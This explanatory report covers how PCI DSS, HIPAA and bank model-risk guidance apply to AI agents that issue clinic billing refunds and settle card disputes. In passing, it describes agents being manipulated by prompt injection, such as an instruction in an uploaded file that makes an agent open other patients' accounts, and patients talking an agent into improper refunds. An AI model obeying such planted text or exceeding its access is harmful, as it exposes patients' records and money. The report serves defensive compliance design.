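PCI DSS covers organisations that store, process or transmit card data or could affect its security. A clinic that takes cards is a merchant, and the software company is its third-party service provider. PCI SSC leaves enforcement to others. The card networks and acquirers, the banks that process merchants' card payments, decide who must prove compliance and how. Hiring a compliant provider does not make a clinic compliant, but the provider's evidence can cover the requirements it handles for the clinic.

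A Qualified Security Assessor works for a firm that PCI SSC has approved. The assessor confirms which systems are in scope, tests the requirements that apply, and records the results in a Report on Compliance. To test a requirement, the assessor can examine documents and data, interview staff, and observe people at work or systems responding to input. A control that engineers plan to install next month counts as not in place. The software company may keep the report confidential, but PCI SSC expects the company to give customers a shorter form called an Attestation of Compliance, which is not an accountant's attestation.

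PCI SSC sets no fixed sample sizes. The assessor selects the sample from the complete population without influence from the company, and a sample of applications must include every version in use. If the agent ran on two model versions during the year, an assessor who followed this rule closely would want records from both. A sample must contain more than one item unless only one exists or the assessor has confirmed that an automated control is "functioning as programmed". The exception for automated controls is the PCI DSS equivalent of the test of one, so it suits the $200 limit in the refund tool but not an instruction to the language model.

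### Keeping the agent away from card numbers

Scope determines how much of PCI DSS applies to the agent. At its centre is the cardholder data environment, which consists of the systems, people and processes that store, process or transmit card data, plus any systems with unrestricted connections to them. Systems elsewhere are also in scope if they could affect the security of card data. A company can shrink the environment through segmentation, by isolating the card systems from the rest of its network. PCI SSC recommends segmentation but doesn't require it. Without it, a company must treat its entire network as in scope.

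To leave a system out of scope, the company must show that the system could not affect the security of card data "even if that component was compromised". For the billing agent, the assessor would assume that an attacker controls the model and can send any command the agent's credentials permit. If the attacker still could not reach or endanger a card number, the assessor needs evidence only about the restrictions around the agent, not about how well it normally behaves.

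Tokenization is a common way to meet this test. It replaces the card number with a token, a substitute value that is useless to a thief who lacks access to the company's account at its payment processor. A refund might then work as follows:

1. The patient originally pays by entering a card number on a page that the processor hosts.
2. The processor stores the number and gives the billing company a token.
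3. The agent decides on a refund and sends the token and an amount to a refund service.
4. The refund service checks the $200 limit, confirms that the payment belongs to the signed-in patient, and forwards the request.
5. The processor looks up the card and returns the money.

The agent may see the last four digits so that it can tell the patient which card will receive the refund, but it never needs the full number. A company that has to store card numbers itself can get much of the same benefit by keeping them in an isolated service that receives refund requests and returns only "accepted" or "rejected".

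An assessor can check either arrangement with a few tests. The company provides a diagram of where card data flows, and the assessor searches the agent's database and logs for card numbers. The assessor then uses the agent's credential to request a card number from the refund service and to try to connect directly to the systems that store card numbers. These tests are convincing because the refund service has only a few functions, and none returns a card number.

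An agent that held card numbers and had instructions not to reveal them would be much harder to assess. Even if the assessor sent it 500 manipulative messages and none worked, an attacker could still find one that did.

Even an agent that never sees a card number may be in scope. If it can edit the web page where patients pay, an attacker who controlled the agent could redirect card numbers as patients typed them. The assessor therefore has to consider every tool the agent has.

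Patients can also bypass the design by typing a card number into the chat or uploading a photograph of the card. The number might then reach the AI developer's servers, the conversation log and any second model that monitors the agent. When card data arrives through an unintended channel, PCI SSC lets the company either bring the channel into scope and secure it, or securely delete the data and take measures to prevent a recurrence. Ordinary software can block most typed card numbers before they reach the model by checking their length and check digit. It will probably miss numbers spelled out in words, so the assessor should still search a sample of conversations.

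All of this protects card data, not money. An improper refund paid by an agent that uses only tokens breaks no PCI DSS requirement. In its September 2025 principles on AI in payment environments, PCI SSC suggests limiting how much or how often an AI system can spend with a token, but describes such limits as "beyond the scope of PCI requirements". The $200 limit is a good control, but the company could remove it and still comply.

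### The requirements for an agent in scope

Suppose the assessor keeps the agent in scope because it runs on the same network where the company stores card numbers. Requirement 7.2.5 limits application and system accounts to the privileges the system needs to work. The billing agent needs to read balances and request refunds, but not to query stored card numbers, raise its own refund limit or delete logs. The assessor compares the account's privileges with those the agent's job requires. Under 7.2.5.1, the company must also review that access at intervals justified by a risk analysis, and management must acknowledge that the access is still appropriate. Both requirements have been mandatory since March 31, 2025.

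Practitioners differ on how well these categories fit an agent. Munera, a former assessor, treats an agent as one more identity in *AI in Payment Environments*. Revilla, in *PCI DSS and the AI Agent Era*, argues that an agent is neither a human user nor a conventional service account, because it can act across several systems and its inputs can manipulate it. The disagreement matters little for what the agent can reach, since a restriction on its account applies in both cases. Revilla's argument is stronger for actions the account permits, such as a refund that a patient talks the agent into issuing.

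Requirements 8.2 and 8.6 cover identity and credentials. Each user needs a unique ID, and the company may use shared credentials only as an approved exception, provided it can still trace every action to an individual. A person may log in through an application account only in exceptional circumstances, for a limited time and with management's approval. The company must also change application account passwords periodically. The shared "billing-service" account would break several of these rules, so PCI DSS addresses the attribution problem more firmly than SOC 2 does. Munera also calls an AI system's use of a shared credential with broad database access "a finding".

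The rules are less clear for an agent that operates a web browser and logs in through the same screen as the staff. Requirement 8.6 restricts this kind of login when a person does it, but read literally, it might not apply to the agent. An assessor could reasonably ask the company to treat the agent's logins the same way, but that would be an interpretation of the requirement.

Under requirement 10.2, logs must record the user, the type of event, the date and time, whether it succeeded, where it originated, and which data or system it affected. These fields can establish that the agent's account requested a certain refund, but they don't include the conversation that led to the refund or the model version. Revilla recommends logging every tool call with its parameters and outcome, after removing sensitive values. If a company copies whole conversations into its logs without removing those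 values, it may also copy card numbers, which would bring the logs into PCI DSS scope as stored card data.

Under Requirement 6.5, the company must document the reason for each change and its effect on security, obtain approval, test the change, and prepare a way to recover if it fails. After a "significant change", it must also confirm that all applicable PCI DSS requirements are still in place. PCI SSC lists several events that a company must evaluate as possible significant changes, including replacements of software in the cardholder data environment and changes to vendors' services that support that environment. A new model version could fall under both. The assessor can therefore ask for a written evaluation of each new version, which is more specific than anything in the SOC 2 criterion for changes. The evaluation would be about security, so a new version that protected card data but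 approved twice as many improper refunds could still pass.

Requirement 11.4 covers penetration tests, in which specialists attack the company's systems with its permission. The company must test its systems from inside and outside its network at least once a year and after significant changes, using qualified testers who are independent of the people responsible for the systems. A service provider must also test its segmentation every six months. The application tests must cover injection flaws, in which an attacker passes commands to a program disguised as data. That category arguably includes prompt injection, but Munera points out that version 4 never mentions it. A company could comply after a test in which nobody sent the agent a message, so the assessor should check what the testers attacked.

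When testers find an exploitable weakness, the company fixes it and has them test again. Retesting works well for a database query, because a proper fix blocks the whole class of malicious input. If the company instead fixes an agent by adding a sentence to its instructions, the original attack may fail in the retest while a paraphrase of it succeeds. Removing the permission the attack exploited is a better fix, and the testers can verify it.

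The model's developer may fall under requirement 12.8, which covers third-party service providers. The company must vet these providers, have written agreements with them, record which party is responsible for each requirement, and check their compliance status at least once a year. Revilla advises treating the developer as such a provider because it receives the company's prompts. This is clearly right if the prompts can contain card numbers, but more debatable if tokenization works and the chat filter removes stray numbers.

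Requirement 12.8 obliges the customer to monitor a provider's compliance status, but does not oblige the provider to be compliant. If the developer's service could affect the security of card data, however, the relevant requirements become part of the billing company's own assessment, and they are not in place until the developer supplies evidence. The company should check which services that evidence covers, because an AI developer could have an Attestation of Compliance that covers the cards it charges for subscriptions but not the service that runs the model. *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Understanding PCI DSS Third-Party Service Providers* (Malone, 2026) announced a supplement on these relationships, which PCI SSC released on November 10, 2026.

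### The customized approach, worked through

So far the company has followed PCI SSC's defined approach, in which it meets each requirement as written and the assessor follows the published testing procedures. For most requirements, a company may instead use the customized approach and meet the requirement's stated objective with a control it designs itself. PCI SSC intends this approach for companies with mature risk management, and a company that assesses itself by questionnaire cannot use it.

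Suppose the billing company gives its agent no standing access to the refund service. Each time a patient signs in, ordinary software issues a permission that covers only that patient's payments and expires after ten minutes. The software issues 40,000 of these a month. This is safer than a permanent permission, but it fits poorly with the periodic review in 7.2.5.1. A manager who looked up the agent's privileges on the day of the review might find none, and nobody is going to read 40,000 expired permissions. The company decides to customize:

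1. **The objective.** For 7.2.5.1, management must periodically verify that the privileges of application accounts are correct, and the company must fix any that are not.
2. **The company's control.** Management approves a written rule for what a permission may cover and how long it may last. Every night a separate program compares each permission with the rule and reports violations. Every month the head of billing reviews the rule, the violations and the repairs, and signs the result.
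3. **The controls matrix.** In this document the company describes the control, where and when it operates, who is responsible for it, how it meets the objective, how the company tested it, and how the company will keep it working.
4. **The targeted risk analysis.** The company identifies the harm that the original requirement prevents, which here is leftover access that an attacker could use. It then explains why its own control protects card data at least as well. Senior management approves the analysis, and the company repeats it every year.
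5. **The assessor's tests.** There is no published procedure for this control, so the assessor devises one and documents it. An assessor who helped design the control may not test it.

The assessor might create two improper permissions in a test system, one for the wrong patient and one that lasts an hour, and see whether the nightly program reports both. The assessor could also compare the number of permissions that the refund service accepted in September with the number that the program checked, then read the monthly reviews and trace several violations to their repair. The control should pass if the program reported both permissions, the totals matched, and the company fixed the violations promptly.

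The control should fail if the refund service accepted 40,000 permissions but the program checked only 37,000, perhaps because an old version of the agent still obtained its permissions another way. It should also fail if the head of billing signed the reviews without opening the list of violations, because the objective calls for verification by management. It could also fail if one engineer can change both the rule and the program that enforces it.

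A company could not use this approach to defend an agent that had broad access and a good record. The objective for 7.2.5 is that access rights are "limited to only the access needed". Instructing the agent not to look at other patients' cards does not narrow its access rights, so even 10,000 clean test conversations would not show that the objective was met.

The matrix, the analysis and the tests together resemble a small safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They take a lot of work, so Munera expects most companies to stay with the defined approach.

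### PCI SSC's guidance on AI

The first of PCI SSC's three documents on AI, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (March 2025), allows assessors to use AI to review documents or draft reports if they tell the client, obtain consent and check the output. They may not let it decide whether a company has met a requirement. If a company uses its own AI tool to monitor compliance, the assessor cannot rely on the tool's conclusions about the evidence and must do their own sampling, examination and interviews. For example, if the billing company had a second language model check the agent's permissions, the model's report that everything was in order could not replace the assessor's own tests.

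The AI principles followed in September 2025 and apply to companies that use AI in payment systems, including agents. PCI SSC grouped them by what AI systems must be, should not be, should be and may be. The only "must" is that companies deploy and manage AI systems in compliance with the applicable PCI requirements. This adds no new duty, but companies cannot use the excuse that a model is too complex to assess, because PCI SSC says complexity "does not remove the need to meet any applicable requirement".

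The other principles are advice, and much of it suits the billing agent. The agent should have its own credentials, which the company can easily revoke, and one person should be responsible for its actions. It should not give management-level approvals, because it cannot accept responsibility, but it may provide input to a person who gives them. Where possible, the logs should be good enough to audit the prompts and the model's reasoning. PCI SSC also advises companies to plan for the agent as a potential "malicious insider", and to validate it before and throughout deployment. The validation principle comes closest to testing the agent's behaviour, but it includes no error rate or number of tests that an assessor could apply.

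The most recent document, *Security Considerations for AI Systems*, came out in October 2026. *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions involving cardholder data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the document's approach as "least agency", which limits both what a system can access and what it can do. Controls independent of the AI system, such as network isolation, should enforce these limits. Companies should test these safeguards, including by deliberately trying to bypass them, before testing extensively whether the product works.

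PCI SSC also advises against letting one AI system do all three of the following: access sensitive data, communicate with outsiders and take unrestricted input from untrusted sources. The billing agent does all three, because it reads patient accounts and talks to anyone who signs in. The company could split the work between an agent that talks to patients and another that can request refunds but receives only a payment reference, an amount and a reason code.

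According to Pogorelec, the guidance describes two ways to supervise an agent. A person can approve each task, or the agent can act under monitoring, provided the company defines the permitted actions, the events that trigger a shutdown and a way to reverse mistakes. For agents that can see unencrypted card numbers, the guidance calls for explicit human approval of any action involving that data. A company that wants its agent to issue small refunds unattended therefore has another reason to use tokens. Pogorelec also reports a warning that reviewers may trust AI output too much and miss its errors. An assessor could test for this by checking whether the approver ever rejects the agent's requests.

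In *Just Published*, Malone announced the October document as an information supplement, which by PCI SSC's definition does not replace or extend the standard. The press release in IT Business Net's *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments* (2026) also describes the guidance as not mandatory. An assessor can use it to ask better questions but cannot fail the billing company for ignoring it, unless the omission also breaks a numbered requirement. A later version of the standard could change this. PCI SSC took comments on version 4.0.1 in June and July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*.

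## HIPAA: an agent that reads patient records

The billing agent reads patients' bills, which can reveal health information through charges for an HIV test or weekly psychiatric appointments. HIPAA therefore protects billing records as well as medical ones. Under the law, the clinic is a covered entity, and the software company is its business associate because it handles patient information on the clinic's behalf. The AI developer also becomes a business associate if patient information reaches its model.

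HIPAA has no official certificate, so a company's evidence matters mainly when the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) investigates a complaint or a breach, or runs one of its occasional audits. A private firm's "HIPAA certified" badge does not protect a company from an investigation. OCR's investigators ask what the company knew and did before the event, which may have happened years earlier. Unlike in a SOC 2 examination, the billing company cannot predict which week or patient they will ask about.

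When patient information reaches someone who should not have it, the company must treat it as a breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. Suppose an instruction hidden in an uploaded document causes the agent to open other patients' accounts for two hours. The company might be able to use a complete log to establish that the agent opened 37 accounts. If the log is missing or incomplete, the company may have to assume that every account the agent could reach was exposed, and HHS publishes breaches that affect 500 people or more.

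### What OCR looks for

In April 2026, OCR released a video about managing security risks. According to Mintz's *OCR Video Emphasizes Ongoing Risk Management Under the HIPAA Security Rule*, a law firm's summary, OCR does not accept policies and procedures alone as evidence of compliance. It looks for documents showing that the company put its security measures in place, such as:

- plans for fixing risks, with dates;
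- meeting notes or internal messages that show progress;
- management approvals;
- screenshots and configuration settings;
- audit logs and monitoring records.

An auditor would call most of this "inspection." For the billing agent, the auditor would give little weight to a policy that "the agent accesses only the current patient's account" and much more to a dated copy of the database permissions, with logs of the requests that the database refused.

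A 2021 law requires HHS to consider whether a company had recognised security practices, such as those based on federal cybersecurity guidance, in place for the previous 12 months. Good evidence of these practices can reduce a penalty or end an audit early, but it doesn't make the company immune.

### The Security Rule applied to the agent

HIPAA's Security Rule covers electronic patient information. OCR's director, Paula Stannard, told a conference in April 2026 that the rule applies to AI as it does to any other technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026). Agents are therefore not exempt and have no separate standards to meet.

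The company starts with a risk analysis. HHS's *January 2026 OCR Cybersecurity Newsletter* (2026) describes this as an accurate and thorough assessment of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all the electronic patient information a company holds. Covering all of it is difficult with an agent because the agent creates copies. Patient information spreads from the billing database to the same places as a card number typed into the chat, such as the AI developer's servers. Any past billing requests the company uses to test new model versions also contain patient information. An analysis of the database alone would miss most of these places.

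The analysis should then cover what could go wrong in each place. Stannard named data leakage, data poisoning and the exposure of patient information where no business associate agreement exists. The billing company would need to add risks specific to its agent, such as a patient getting it to discuss someone else's bill. No single method is mandatory, but O'Connor, Erdmann and Colgan Dunlap (2026) warn in *OCR's Risk Analysis Initiative* that a formulaic analysis will not satisfy OCR.

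The next step is risk management, in which the company reduces the risks it found to a "reasonable and appropriate" level. Suppose the March analysis finds that the agent could open the wrong patient's account, and the company plans to have software tie each conversation to one account by May. If engineers finish on time, the ticket, the approval and the new configuration are good evidence. If the task is still open when a breach occurs in November, the March analysis becomes evidence against the company, because it proves that management knew about the risk. Mintz notes that OCR often finds "willful neglect" in such cases, and that penalties can accumulate per day and per violation if the company does not correct the problem within 30 days.

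A company might claim that it had reduced the risk by instructing the model never to open another account. The Security Rule doesn't specify whether such an instruction is an adequate safeguard. But in one investigation, OCR found a four-character password requirement too weak to be reasonable and appropriate. It could easily take the same view of an instruction when a software restriction was available and cheap.

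The access control standard applies directly to agents because it limits access to "persons or software programs" that have been granted rights. The billing company must also assign each user a unique name or number for tracking. An agent that uses an employee's login would defeat that tracking. Accounts left behind by retired agents are also a risk. HHS describes a company that uninstalls its backup software without noticing that the software's privileged account remains. The billing company therefore needs evidence that it removed each retired agent's account.

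Under the authentication standard, a company must verify that "a person or entity seeking access" is who or what they claim to be. This applies to the agent when it connects to the database and to whoever is talking to the agent. If the agent judges from the conversation whether it is talking to the patient, a former husband who knows her date of birth may get access to her records. Requiring patients to sign in before the conversation starts avoids relying on the model's judgment.

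HIPAA's audit controls requirement calls for the company to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing patient information. Unlike PCI DSS, it does not list the fields a log must contain. A separate provision requires regular review of the logs. The alert settings and tickets that an accountant would inspect for SOC 2 would also serve as evidence here.

The evaluation standard is the closest the Security Rule comes to change management for agents. When an operational change affects the security of patient information, the company must do a new technical and nontechnical evaluation of its safeguards and document the result. Giving the agent a tool that can open scanned letters is clearly such a change. A new model version probably is too, since it may be easier to manipulate than the last one. The rule lets the company choose the tests, so OCR could more easily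 fault the company for doing no evaluation than for doing a superficial one.

Finally, the software company needs a business associate agreement with each clinic and another with the AI developer. Without the second, it is not allowed to send patient information to the model. Morgan Lewis suggests that these agreements restrict the use of patient information for training models and give the clinic a right to audit. An agreement is evidence of what the developer promised, so the company may also want a vendor report or another check on whether the developer kept its promise.

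Like PCI DSS, the Security Rule does not cover whether a patient was owed a refund.

### Did the agent need to read that?

The Security Rule mostly concerns who can get at patient information, while the Privacy Rule also limits how much of it a permitted user should see. Under the Privacy Rule's minimum-necessary standard, the clinic and the software company must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request only the information they need for the purpose. The standard exempts disclosures to the patient herself, among others, so the agent may show a signed-in patient her whole account. But it does apply to deciding on a refund, which is a payment activity, and whatever the agent reads for that decision may also go to the AI developer.

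Suppose a patient asks whether the clinic has received her $60 payment. The agent opens her account, reads eight years of charges, including some for fertility treatment, and correctly answers that the payment arrived on Tuesday. The log records the agent's identity, the account, the data it read and the time. An investigator could use the log to prove that the agent read the fertility charges, but not that it needed them to answer her question.

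The agent needed only the recent payments, but it read the whole account. The investigator can work that out from the patient's question, which an ordinary access log does not contain. Monitoring would probably not flag the read either, since the agent was authorised to open the account and opened only one. The cause may be mundane, such as an engineer building one tool that returns the whole account because that was simpler than building five.

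Linking each read to its conversation would let a reviewer compare what the agent read with what the patient asked. An experienced biller might review 50 conversations a month and mark every read that a competent clerk would not have needed. This gives the company an estimate of how often its agent reads too much, though reviewers will sometimes disagree.

HIPAA requires a clinic to identify which classes of its staff need access to patient information, which categories of information they need, and any conditions on that access. It does not require the clinic to justify every read separately. A clinic can reasonably let a human biller see whole accounts, because changing her permissions before every phone call would be impractical. Software can change an agent's permissions in a fraction of a second, so it is harder to argue that the agent needs the same standing access as the biller it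 replaced.

The company could instead set the agent's access separately for each task:

| The patient's request | What the agent may read |
|---|---|
| "Did my payment arrive?" | Payments in the last 90 days |
| "Why was I charged $340?" | The disputed charge, its service code and the insurer's response |
| "You charged me twice" | Charges and payments for the dates in question |
| Anything else | The current balance, until a clinic employee allows more |

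The patient would choose the type of request from a menu, and ordinary software would issue the matching permission. If the model chose the type, a confused or manipulated agent could pick the one that gave it the most data. The company would write down why each task needs the listed information and have the clinic approve the list.

With these limits, an investigator can judge much of the necessity question by checking what the agent can access. The investigator can read the list and its reasons, start a conversation about a payment, and confirm that the database rejects a request for service codes. Under these limits, the agent in the earlier example could not have read the fertility charges. An agent can still read more than necessary within a task, since a patient who disputes one charge may have ten on the same date. The list also depends on someone's judgment about what each task needs.

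The company can test that judgment by running the agent twice on 300 past questions about payments in a secure test system, once with the whole account and once with only the last 90 days of payments. Such a test would be difficult to run with people. If the answers are equally accurate, the agent didn't need the rest of the account. If accuracy falls on questions about older payments, the company has a documented reason to extend the period. HIPAA doesn't require this test, but it would be much better evidence of reasonable effort than a policy that just restates the "minimum necessary" standard.

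HHS proposed in 2021 to exempt some disclosures for care coordination from the standard. That exemption would do little for an agent that handles refunds, but other parts of the final rule, published on November 19, 2026, could affect it. According to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026), clinics will have 15 days instead of 30 to answer patients who request their records, and the rule's definition of an electronic health record includes billing data. The rule takes effect on January 19, 2027, as GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms, and clinics have another 180 days to comply.

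A patient may well type such a request into the billing chat. If the agent treats it as a question about her balance, the clinic could miss the deadline without knowing it had one. The clinic can reduce the risk by directing patients to a form, and the company can test whether the agent recognises requests in different wordings. This is one of the few places where a mistake by the model could lead directly to a HIPAA complaint without any security failure. OCR also plans to prioritise cases where patients were denied access to their records, according to Morgan Lewis.

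### What OCR has penalised

Three settlements are particularly relevant to AI agents, but none involved one, so applying them to agents is an inference. Because they resolved alleged violations without a court ruling, they are better evidence of OCR's priorities than of what a court would decide.

A ransomware attack on BST, an accounting and advisory firm in New York, affected patient information that the firm held for a client. O'Connor and colleagues report that the case against BST concerned its failure to conduct an accurate and thorough risk analysis. BST agreed in August 2025 to pay $175,000. It also had to prepare a plan for the risks it found, update its policies and training, and accept two years of monitoring by OCR.

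The attack took place in 2019 and BST reported it in February 2020, more than five years before the settlement. On that timetable, the billing company could be explaining in 2032 what its agent did this year. By then the AI developer will probably have withdrawn the model, so nobody could run it again. HIPAA requires companies to keep the documentation it calls for, including risk analyses, for six years. Whether this covers raw logs is less clear, and a company that deletes its agent's logs after 90 days may be unable to answer OCR's questions.

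Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State paid $240,000 in 2023 after 23 security guards used their own logins to view the medical records of 419 people without a job-related reason. The logins were valid, so the hospital's access controls had worked as configured. It was easy to show that the reads were unnecessary because a guard's job doesn't involve reading medical records. The billing agent's job is to read accounts, so an investigator would have to look at each task to judge whether its reads were necessary.

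Montefiore Medical Center in New York paid $4.75 million in 2024 to settle OCR's allegations that it had failed, among other things, to analyse risks and monitor activity in systems that held patient information. An employee had stolen the information of 12,517 patients in 2013 and sold it to identity thieves, and the hospital learned of the theft from the police two years later. An agent with broad access and logs that nobody reads would leave the billing company in a similar position. An attacker who manipulated the agent could copy records much faster than an employee.

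OCR opened its Risk Analysis Initiative in the fall of 2024 to investigate missing or inadequate risk analyses. BST's settlement was the tenth under the initiative, and Stannard has said that OCR will extend it to companies that lack a detailed plan for managing their risks. HHS (2026) announced another ransomware settlement in June, with the employee benefit plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts. In OCR's audits of 2016 and 2017, 86 percent of covered entities and 83 percent of business associates were not substantially meeting the risk analysis requirement.

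These cases suggest how OCR might treat a company that deployed an agent after its last risk analysis. Suppose the billing company completed an analysis in March, launched the agent in June, and reported in September that the agent had disclosed patients' accounts. O'Connor and colleagues expect HHS to request a company's most recent risk analysis in any assessment. Even an excellent analysis from March would not cover the agent, the developer's servers or the conversation log. OCR could reasonably conclude that the company had never analysed the risk that led to the breach.

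O'Connor and colleagues recommend updating the analysis at least once a year. That is too slow for a product whose model and tools change several times a year. The company would do better to update the relevant part whenever the agent gets a new tool, category of data, model or recipient for its output. Each update could be a dated page, provided it records a decision and someone carries the decision out.

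### The proposed Security Rule

On January 6, 2025, HHS proposed to replace much of the current rule's flexibility with specific requirements. A company would have to keep a written inventory of the technology that handles electronic patient information and a map of how that information moves, and update both at least once a year and after relevant changes. The billing company would have to list its agent in the inventory and would probably have to include the AI developer on the map.

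The risk analysis would have to be in writing and cover specified topics. HHS says in the proposal that it expects companies to include their AI tools and to consider the type and amount of patient information each tool accesses, who receives that information, and who receives the tool's output. These questions are worth asking about the billing agent now, but they concern where information goes. HHS did not propose a test of how often an agent makes mistakes.

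The proposal would also make nearly all safeguards mandatory, largely ending the distinction between "required" and "addressable" ones. At present, a company must assess whether an addressable safeguard, such as encrypting stored data, is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If it isn't, the company must document why and adopt an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. Under the proposal, an investigator could check whether the conversation log was encrypted without having to judge the company's reasons for leaving it unencrypted.

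The most useful change for clinics might be the one that would require each business associate to verify to the clinic in writing, at least once a year, that it has the required technical safeguards in place. A person with suitable expertise would have to analyse the systems, and someone with authority at the company would have to certify the analysis. The clinic would then get regular evidence about the billing company without waiting for a breach, although the company could use its own expert. Companies would also have to audit their own compliance every year.

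Some of the requirements are imprecise. In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the EHR Association objects that the proposal requires encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming the standards or the sources. Two assessors could consult different sources and reach different conclusions about the same system.

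HHS has not adopted the proposal. It received nearly 5,000 comments, and more than 100 health systems and other provider organisations joined a letter asking HHS to withdraw the changes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. OCR was still reviewing the comments in April 2026. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government then reclassified the proposal as a "long-term action" in its regulatory agenda and moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027. In November, the EHR Association still described the delay as lasting until at least July 2027.

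Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* suggests that HHS may revise or delay some provisions of the proposed rule because the changes are so broad, and notes that the existing rule remains fully enforceable. For now, the billing company may still leave its conversation log unencrypted if it has a good reason, but it should write the reason down before OCR asks for it.

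## Bank model-risk guidance: from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Neither PCI DSS nor HIPAA requires the billing company to show that its agent pays the right refunds, and a SOC 2 report covers this only if the company promised correct refunds. Bank supervisors came closer to such a requirement in April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks to have independent people check whether their models gave good answers. Bankers know this guidance by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which does not cover generative or agentic AI.

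### Validation under SR 11-7

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Fraud-scoring software is a typical example. It takes the amount of a card payment, the shop's location and the customer's past purchases, and estimates the probability that a thief made the payment.

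The agencies wrote the guidance after the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks relied on complex risk models that failed badly under market stress, and too few people inside the banks questioned them, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion essay in American Banker. The agencies' remedy was "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on their incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the launch date, and no influence if nobody reads their reports.

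Validation under SR 11-7 had three parts:

- Conceptual soundness: the validator examines the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran.
- Ongoing monitoring: after launch, the bank keeps checking that the model works as customers, products and markets change.
- Outcomes analysis: the bank compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.

All three are fairly straightforward for a fraud score. The validator can read the list of variables and ask why each should predict fraud. If the model gave 1,000 payments a 5 percent probability of fraud, about 50 of them should turn out to be fraudulent, and the bank can repeat the comparison every month. Outcomes analysis checks whether the model's answer was right, whereas an auditor who tests an approval step checks whether somebody approved the payment.

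### Validating an agent that settles card disputes

Suppose a bank uses an agent to settle disputes over card payments of up to $500. A customer writes that she never made an $85 purchase, or that a shop never delivered her lamp. The agent reads the payment record and the shop's evidence, may ask her questions, and then credits her account, denies the claim or passes it to an analyst. The bank wrote the agent's instructions and built its tools, but it rents the language model from an AI developer.

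It was debatable whether SR 11-7 covered such an agent, because an output like "claim denied" is not a quantitative estimate. A cautious bank might have validated the agent anyway.

The validator would start with the design. She could compare the agent's instructions with the bank's dispute policy and check what each tool can do. She might object that the agent has no access to delivery records and so has to take somebody's word about the lamp. She can review these parts because the bank built them and can show them to her. She couldn't review the language model the same way, because its developer probably won't disclose its training data or internal workings. Full access might not help much, since nobody can yet extract a rule for judging customers' stories from a model's billions of numerical settings.

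SR 11-7 partly addressed this problem by letting a bank without access to a vendor's code rely more on benchmarking against other models and on sensitivity analysis, in which the validator changes an input slightly and checks the output. For the dispute agent, she could rewrite 100 customers' messages in an angrier tone or in poorer English while keeping the facts the same. If the decisions change, the agent is responding to something it should ignore. If they don't, she has learned that the rewording didn't affect those 100 decisions, but she still has no theory of why the model should decide disputes well.

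Outcomes analysis is also difficult, because the bank often never learns whether its decision was right. When it credits $85 and writes off the loss, nobody finds out whether the customer made the purchase. When it denies a claim, an honest customer may give up, and her case looks the same as a correct denial. The disputes that get a definite result, such as those a customer appeals, are not typical.

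The bank could use expert judgment as a substitute. Suppose two experienced analysts independently decide 400 closed disputes without seeing the agent's decisions, and they agree on 352. The agent reached a different decision on 11 of those 352, an error rate of about 3 percent. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true rate for disputes of this kind is probably between 2 and 5.5 percent. If nine of the 11 errors are wrongful denials, the agent is saving the bank money at its customers' expense, which the overall error rate would not show.

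The other 48 disputes have no agreed answer, so an accuracy figure for them would mean little. The validator could instead run the agent five times on each. If 20 of the 48 get different decisions across runs, customers with the same case are getting different treatment by chance, and the bank might send such disputes to an analyst. A sample of 400 is too small to reveal rare and serious errors, but it gives the bank a measured error rate, which none of the other regimes requires.

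Frequent updates affect monitoring the most. Suppose a contested denial takes 60 days to resolve and the developer replaces the model every 90 days. When a version is replaced, the bank has complete outcomes only for disputes from that version's first month. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, and an annual review would cover one version in four. The bank can pay to stay on a fixed version for a while and run the 400 disputes through every new version before switching. It would also need to add new disputes regularly, because dishonest customers change their stories.

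SR 11-7 also treated overrides, where staff replace a model's output with their own judgment, as evidence about the model. If analysts often override the agent and turn out to be right, the agent needs to be improved. A low override rate is harder to interpret, since the agent could be accurate or the analysts could have stopped checking its output.

The agent can be subject to effective challenge, but only within the bank. If the validator finds that the agent denies more claims from customers who write poor English, she may be able to delay the launch, rewrite the instructions or limit the agent to simple disputes, but she can't make the developer retrain its model. The bank is also likely to have fewer people who understand language models than who understand fraud scores. It might ask a second language model to criticise the agent, but both may miss the same problems, particularly if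 they come from the same developer.

### The replacement of April 2026

Along with SR 11-7, the agencies rescinded other documents, including a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering and the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Davis Polk's *Key changes under the federal banking agencies' revised model risk management guidance* (2026) reports that many people in the industry had regarded SR 11-7 as overly prescriptive.

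The new definition of a model is narrower than the one in SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of SR 26-2, limits the term to complex quantitative methods whose estimates rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. The agencies added the word "complex," dropped mathematical theories from the list, and excluded simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no such theory behind it.

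The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still find it relevant if it has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. In 2025, the OCC had already told community banks that its guidance did not require annual model validation.

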